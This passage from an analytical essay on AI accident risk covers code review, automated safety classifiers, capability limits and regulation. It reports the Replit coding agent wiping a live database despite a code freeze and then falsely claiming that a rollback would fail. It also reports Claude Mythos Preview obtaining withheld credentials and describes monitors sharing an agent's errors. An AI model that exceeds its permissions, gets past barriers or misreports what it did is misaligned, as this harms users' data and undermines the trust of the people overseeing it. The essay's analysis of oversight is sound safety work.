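People checked a smaller share of the changes, and the work got no worse as measured by the share later reversed. But the company was also producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. If the share with no human reviewer rose from 11 to 32 percent, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of reversals also rose. He and colleagues estimate that developers made 1.4 times as many reversals with AI as before, and 1.8 times as many changes overall.

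Counting reversals also misses much of what can go wrong, because a developer who finds a fault may repair it with a new change and leave the old one in place. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They found weak evidence against a surge of new bugs, since developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

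A fault leads to a reversal only if someone notices it, and people will notice fewer faults if fewer of them read the code. A count of reversals also doesn't show how much harm a fault did before someone removed it, or whether the code will be harder to maintain in five years. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

Trust doesn't seem to explain the decline in review at this company. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others, and left about 9 percent more comments on them. The number of people reviewing code had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to read. Supervision can weaken even if nobody believes the AI has become more reliable, because AI reduces the work of writing code more than the work of checking it.

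Reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 survey respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that, by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46 percent for the rest. AI tends to produce longer changes, which could lower comments per line even if reviewers read just as carefully.

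There is better evidence that reviewers in open-source projects come to trust AI agents more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

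Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers were careless or were responding to better code.

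### The Replit deletion

Code review protects data only if the agent can't access the data directly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could also run commands on the live database, which by Lemkin's account held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the data.

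Lemkin was actively supervising the agent, working with it daily and giving it explicit instructions. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it, so the agent could still do what it had been told not to do. Replit also didn't yet automatically separate the development database, where mistakes do little harm, from the production database that the live application uses. The command took effect without anyone's approval, and Lemkin learned of it only afterwards.

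The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

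A more capable agent might not have made the error. Separate databases would have kept the agent from reaching the live data regardless of its capability, and the backup kept the loss from being permanent. But a more trusting user might have believed the agent's false statement about the rollback and started rebuilding the data by hand, without using the backup.

### Automated checks

If people are poor at checking a steady stream of mostly safe actions, a machine could check them instead. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and it did no worse late in a session.

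The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in all, so the testers caught about 5 percent of its misses, well below their overall rate of 13.6 percent. Using both checks together would have raised the share caught from 89.0 percent to only 89.6 percent.

If those rates held in ordinary use, the classifier would let through about one-eighth as many dangerous commands as people do, enough to offset a nearly eightfold increase in the agent's actions.

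Engineers can also improve an automated check and send the new version to every user. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of harmful actions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the revised version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

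Anthropic also describes an internal incident that resembles the Replit case. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also leave out how often the system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

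An outside test of an earlier version gave a much worse result. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out routine jobs such as cancelling tasks, restarting services and deleting old files. They varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81 percent. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached its last stage of checking, but it still missed about 70 percent of the bad actions that did.

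Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. In the outside test, an action could look routine and still go beyond what the user had asked for, as when an agent cancels everyone's jobs instead of one person's. Many real accidents are like this, so the 89 percent figure is probably too optimistic for them.

An automated check can also make the same errors as the system it checks. For example, Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's mistaken conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. If the agent and the check come from the same company and learn from similar data, a better model may improve both without removing their shared errors.

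Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviewers must make rare, difficult decisions with little practice, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Airports face a similar problem with baggage screening, and one remedy is to add images of fake weapons to the X-rays so that screeners have something to find. A firm could similarly add harmless test errors to the work its staff review, which would also let the firm measure how many errors they catch.

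## Whether accident risk can justify a single capability limit

If neither people nor automated checks reliably catch an AI system's errors, a government could try to stop anyone from building the most capable systems. A single upper limit works well only if the systems below it are acceptable and the systems above it are not. Whether accident risk divides systems this way depends on how it changes with capability.

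### The shape of the acceptable range

Suppose a government will tolerate accident losses of up to $1,000 a month from each firm's AI system. If losses rise with every increase in capability, the acceptable systems are all those below the capability level where losses reach $1,000. If losses instead fall with every increase, the acceptable systems are all those above some level, and an upper limit would ban acceptable systems.

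When losses fall and then rise as capability grows, the range of acceptable capability has both a lower and an upper limit. In the table below, losses start at $1,600, drop by 25 percent with each of the first four doublings of capability, and grow by 50 percent with each doubling after that.

| Doublings of capability | Monthly loss | Within $1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 | No |
| 1 | $1,200 | No |
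| 2 | $900 | Yes |
| 3 | $675 | Yes |
| 4 | $506 | Yes |
| 5 | $759 | Yes |
| 6 | $1,139 | No |

An upper limit after the fifth doubling would ban the last system in the table but allow the first two, which both lose more money than the last.

Losses can also jump each time people give a system more authority, as they did for the online retailer described earlier. The retailer would tolerate losses of up to $1,000. When its agent got 5 percent of actions wrong, losses were $250. By the time the error rate had fallen to 0.1 percent, the retailer had given the agent more authority, and losses were $8,000. At 0.01 percent, losses fell to $800, which was acceptable again. The retailer then extended the agent's authority a second time, and losses rose to $100,000 at the same error rate.

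Filling in the values between those points gives three separate ranges of acceptable error rates, so no single limit can divide acceptable rates from unacceptable ones. While the agent handles only refunds, any rate up to 20 percent is acceptable, but the retailer makes its first extension when the rate falls to 1 percent. Losses then become acceptable again only when the rate falls to 1 in 8,000, and they stay acceptable only until the second extension, at 1 in 10,000. After that, the rate has to be 1 in a million or lower.

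The retailer's decisions, not the model, set two of the boundaries, at 1 percent and at 1 in 10,000. The model with a 1 percent error rate loses the retailer $50 a month before the first extension and $80,000 a month after it. A capability limit has to treat both cases the same way.

### A minimum for each job and no maximum

Giving each level of authority its own rule simplifies the problem. If the agent got every action wrong, the loss would be the number of actions times the share of errors missed times the cost of each missed error. Dividing the $1,000 tolerance by that loss gives the highest acceptable error rate.

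| Agent's authority | Monthly loss if every action is wrong | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | $5,000 | 1 in 5 |
| First extension | $8 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Second extension | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Within each row, a model that makes fewer errors always causes smaller losses. Accident risk therefore justifies requiring a minimum level of competence for each job, but not setting a maximum. People already treat human work this way. Driving tests, for example, keep bad drivers off the road without limiting how skilled a driver can be.

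This assumes supervision stays the same, which it may not. If a better model leads the retailer's staff to stop checking refunds altogether, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. It can't fall further once staff check nothing, so weaker supervision can raise the minimum competence for a job but can't create a maximum.

Accident risk can justify a maximum level of capability only if the severity of errors or the number of actions can keep growing. Either capability itself must make errors more severe, or people must predictably hand over too much to AI systems.

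### Whether capability makes errors more severe

A more capable system can do more harm with the same permissions if it can get past the barriers around it, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did when they obtained withheld credentials. A weaker model that misunderstood the same task might have stopped at the barrier. A system that gets past the barrier increases its own authority in practice, even though the firm has kept its permissions fixed.

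Errors can also become more severe because more capable systems do more powerful work. A weak research assistant that misjudges a design produces something that doesn't work, while a strong one might produce an organism that works and spreads, as in the mirror-life example from Shah and colleagues.

Severity also has to grow quickly for total harm to rise. If the error rate halves each time capability doubles, the average missed error has to become more than twice as harmful.

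To find out whether this happens, researchers could give successive models the same job, permissions and supervision, and record how much damage each missed error caused. Anthropic's tests of destructive and reckless behaviour come fairly close to this. They show that such behaviour doesn't rise steadily with capability, but they measure how often bad actions occur, not how much damage the average one would do. The study would also have to be large, because a few very damaging errors could determine the average.

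Barriers that work limit how severe an accident can be. An agent that can't pay out more than $500 at a time can't lose more than $500 on one payment, however capable it is. The accident-risk case for a capability limit is therefore strongest for systems that are good at getting around restrictions, or whose finished work is dangerous by itself.

### Whether people predictably hand over too much

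People may be right to give better systems more authority, so evidence that they do so isn't enough to justify a capability limit. In Srivastava and Sah's model of automation risk, the level of automation with the lowest total cost falls as failures become more likely or more severe. By the same reasoning, it rises as failures become rarer. A firm gives a system too much authority only if the harm to everyone from the extra accidents outweighs the value of the extra work.

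The "dangerous valley" gives firms a reason to do this when outsiders bear much of the harm. But it is a poor argument for an upper limit on capability, because better systems eventually leave the valley. The retailer's first extension became worthwhile for everyone combined once the error rate fell below about 2.5 percent, which supports making the retailer wait for a better model.

An upper limit would work only if overuse also began at roughly the same level of capability in most firms. The evidence so far doesn't show this. Knight Capital gave a great deal of authority to an order router with almost no intelligence, and researchers let Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submit forms on the live internet. Users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, a change in the user that could happen with any model.

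Better evidence would come from records of how the permissions firms gave AI systems, error rates and losses changed over several upgrades. If losses usually exceeded benefits after models passed a certain capability level, and permits or liability failed to prevent this, the case for a limit at that level would be much stronger.

### Waymo and the freeways

Governments can restrict how people use a system without limiting its capabilities. For example, on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep running on city streets.

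California's DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned Waymo from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

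The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. It must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before driverless freeway trips can resume.

The company also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt to freeway rides in California was the second that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

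A limit on capability could not have made this distinction, because the same cars were acceptable on one kind of road and unacceptable on another. Waymo's good crash record did not settle the question either, since its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The DMV considered a specific weakness in one setting and acted before anyone was hurt.

This was easier with driving because everyone can tell where a freeway begins, and other drivers can see a robotaxi making a mistake. Another driver filmed the Highway 280 incident, and the video spread widely.

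Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways might not reduce injuries. Some passengers will take slower routes through city streets, and others will use the freeway with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash than Waymo's car. A regulator that limits one use has to consider what people will do instead.

### The EU's rules for uses and models

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for both uses and models. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A program that screens job applicants can be on the list even if it is very simple, while a much more capable model that recommends films is not.

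Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to manage the systems' risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act specifically mentions the danger that the people overseeing a system will rely on it too much.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (a 16-month delay) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (a 12-month delay). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amended law still bases its rules on risk.

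The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the European Commission can add models that used less computation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a larger role in enforcement.

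The computation figure marks the point where extra duties begin. It does not cap capability, because a developer may still build and sell a model that exceeds it. Developers can count computation before anyone uses the model, but it is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

Some of the accidents described earlier would fall outside both sets of rules. The list of high-risk uses includes neither a stockbroker's order router nor a coding agent with access to a company's live database. The duties for powerful models fall on the developer, who often doesn't decide what access a customer gives an agent. The list sorts uses mainly by sector, so two systems with very different authority can face the same rules, and an agent with great authority in an unlisted sector can be exempt from them.

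### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter kind of rule, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill faces "long odds" in Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's two definitions of the term: a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a slightly lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that somebody could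 easily modify to do so.

The bill could also make weaker systems illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

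The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold for extra duties in Europe, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI, and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both claims can be true, because the ban on precursors could cover the leading models but not many simpler systems.

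The bill is poorly suited to preventing accidents. None of the five traits named above is a measure of error, although Sanders warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which was an accident. The weapons trait mainly concerns misuse, and the deception trait mainly concerns intent, which is a separate ground for a limit. An unreliable system with none of the traits could still be used legally in a dangerous job unless another rule prohibited it.

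The abilities to get around restrictions and to modify one's own functions are more relevant to accidents. A system with these abilities may be able to escape the limits that keep its errors small, so they come closest to justifying a maximum. But the risk still depends on whether a particular system can defeat the particular barriers around it. A ban on the ability to get around restrictions would cover a system that can break into an ordinary office network but can't break out of a well-protected laboratory.

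### Why limit building anyway

Supporters of a capability limit can accept most of this argument and still prefer a limit, because the better rules, which govern how systems are used, may be impossible to enforce. Only a small number of companies can train the largest models, while millions of people and firms use them. The DMV can find out that a self-driving car has been on a freeway, but a regulator is unlikely to notice when a retailer gives its AI agent the password to another account.

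Firms also tend to give AI systems more authority in small steps. Each step follows a period in which little went wrong, so it looks reasonable by itself, and firms rarely have a natural point at which to stop. A rule on use has to hold at every step and in every firm, whereas a capability limit that keeps a model from being built also keeps every firm from giving it authority.

Competition makes restraint harder. Two retailers might each make $100,000 a month in profit if both let their AI agents handle only refunds. If only one extended its agent's authority, it would take customers from the other and make $130,000, leaving its rival with $70,000. If both did, neither would gain customers, and accidents would reduce their profits to $90,000 each. Each retailer does better by extending its agent's authority, whatever the other does, so both extend it and each makes $10,000 a month less than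 if both had held back.

A rule that binds both retailers would solve this, whether it limits authority or capability. Voluntary promises would fail because each retailer gains by breaking them. Roll Call reports that Casar made a similar point about AI companies, saying that relying on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

A limit on building may also be easier to verify, at least if it applies to computation. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 290,000 days to do 10²⁵ operations. A developer that wants to finish in a month needs roughly 10,000 such chips, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. Inspectors could look for these facilities and for the companies that sell the chips. But after training, people can copy the model and run it on far less equipment.

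Not all capability limits have this advantage. To enforce a ban on systems that can deceive people, inspectors would have to test for deception, and a deceptive system might hide it. Even a computation limit gets weaker with time, because developers need fewer chips as chips get faster and fewer operations as methods improve. Developers may also move their computation abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department seek such an agreement.

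### Keeping safer systems out of existing jobs

The main drawback of a capability limit is that it bans better systems from jobs that people already give to worse ones. If the retailer only ever used its agent for refunds, cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce its losses from $50 a month to $5. A limit that stopped at 1 percent would prevent that improvement and provide no safety benefit. In a hospital or a car, a limit like this could leave in place errors that kill people.

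A limit can also come too late to stop firms from giving AI more authority. The retailer first extended its model's authority when the model had a 1 percent error rate. A ban on anything better would not have prevented that extension, and would have left the retailer losing $80,000 a month, unable to get the model that cut the loss to $800. Before banning better models, a government would need to know that firms are waiting for those models before giving AI more authority.

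Some firms are probably waiting for a better model before they give AI more authority. Suppose every firm starts with refunds and a 1 percent error rate, and some would make the first extension only with a model that has a 0.1 percent rate. Each firm that keeps the better model on refunds saves $45 a month, while each firm that extends loses another $7,950 to accidents. Total accident losses would rise if more than about one firm in 180 extended, because the extra authority adds far more to a firm's losses than the better model saves on refunds.

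But this calculation leaves out the value of the work. By the earlier figures, each extension brings in about $198,000 a month, roughly 25 times the extra losses. A ban would reduce accidents but leave people worse off, unless the true harm were much larger than the retailer's figures. A government worried about harm to outsiders could instead make firms pay for it, and ban only the extensions whose harm still exceeded their value.

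### Tying authority to demonstrated reliability

A more precise rule would give a system each level of authority only after it had proved reliable enough for that level. The retailer's agent could handle refunds after a short trial. To order stock, it would have to show an error rate of 1 in 8,000 or lower. The rule would not limit how capable the agent could be, and a firm that used the agent only for refunds could install a better model after another short trial.

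The rule would need several other parts:

- The trial has to resemble the new work. A good record on refunds is weak evidence about ordering stock.
- Someone has to measure how many errors the supervisors miss.
- A new model, or a large change in the job, requires a new trial.
- The permission has to be easy to withdraw if the record gets worse.

Waymo's permissions in California have some of these features. The company can operate on city streets, but it lost its permission for freeways after repeated errors and can regain it by proving that its cars can handle the conditions that caused those errors. Guest and colleagues recommend a licensing system in which regulators can block specific deployments. Such a system could enforce a similar rule for other kinds of AI, but the licences would have to cover uses as well as models.

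Firms could qualify by improving the model or by controlling it better. Srivastava and Sah argue that firms should shift money from the model to its controls when most failures get through, but their formula doesn't support this as a general rule. In their credit example, where the model fails on 3 percent of applications and 85 percent of failures get through, halving either figure halves the loss. Cutting the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per application, while cutting the share that gets through by one point saves only $15. The better investment depends on what each improvement costs.

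### What it costs to test for rare failures

Demonstrating reliability becomes very expensive when the acceptable error rate is low. If an agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, independently of each other, its chance of completing n trials without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below p, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent. When p is small, that takes about 3/p trials, all without an error. If somebody has to spend $5 checking each result, the retailer's three levels of authority require the following:

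| Agent's authority | Required error rate | Trials without an error | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | 1 in 5 | 14 | $70 |
| First extension | 1 in 8,000 | about 24,000 | about $120,000 |
| Second extension | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about $15 million |

One error in the last test would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million, and even a good agent could easily make one. An agent with half the permitted error rate would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without an error, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still have about a 25 percent chance of making at least one error.

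The retailer could treat the model's ordinary work as the trial, but at 10,000 actions a month it would need 25 years to reach 3 million. Developers would have replaced the model many times by then, and each replacement would restart the count.

Deaths are even harder to test for. American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, and 2.5 billion to show that they are ten times safer. Aviation has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show with the same confidence that they meet it, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 340 years without such a failure.

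Engineers can avoid some of this testing by combining protections and testing each one separately. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions and an automated check misses one error in 1,000, only one action in a million is an uncaught error. Each part needs about 3,000 trials instead of 3 million, although the check must be tested entirely on real or realistic errors. This depends on the two parts failing independently. If the check always misses a tenth of the agent's errors because both misinterpret the same thing, about one action in 10,000 is an uncaught error, a hundred times as many.

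Reducing the severity of errors is often cheaper than showing that they are rarer. If spending limits and backups cut the cost of a missed error under the second extension from $10,000 to $100, the highest acceptable error rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The number of trials needed to show that the system meets it falls from 3 million to about 30,000, and the cost of checking them falls from $15 million to about $150,000.

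For some jobs, no affordable test can show that a system is reliable enough, and no backup can undo its worst error. The rule in those cases is to give no system the authority to do the job. This works for a system that stays within its permissions. But withholding permission doesn't keep a system from the dangerous job if it can get past every barrier its operators can build. The only remaining way to prevent the accident is then not to build or run the system.
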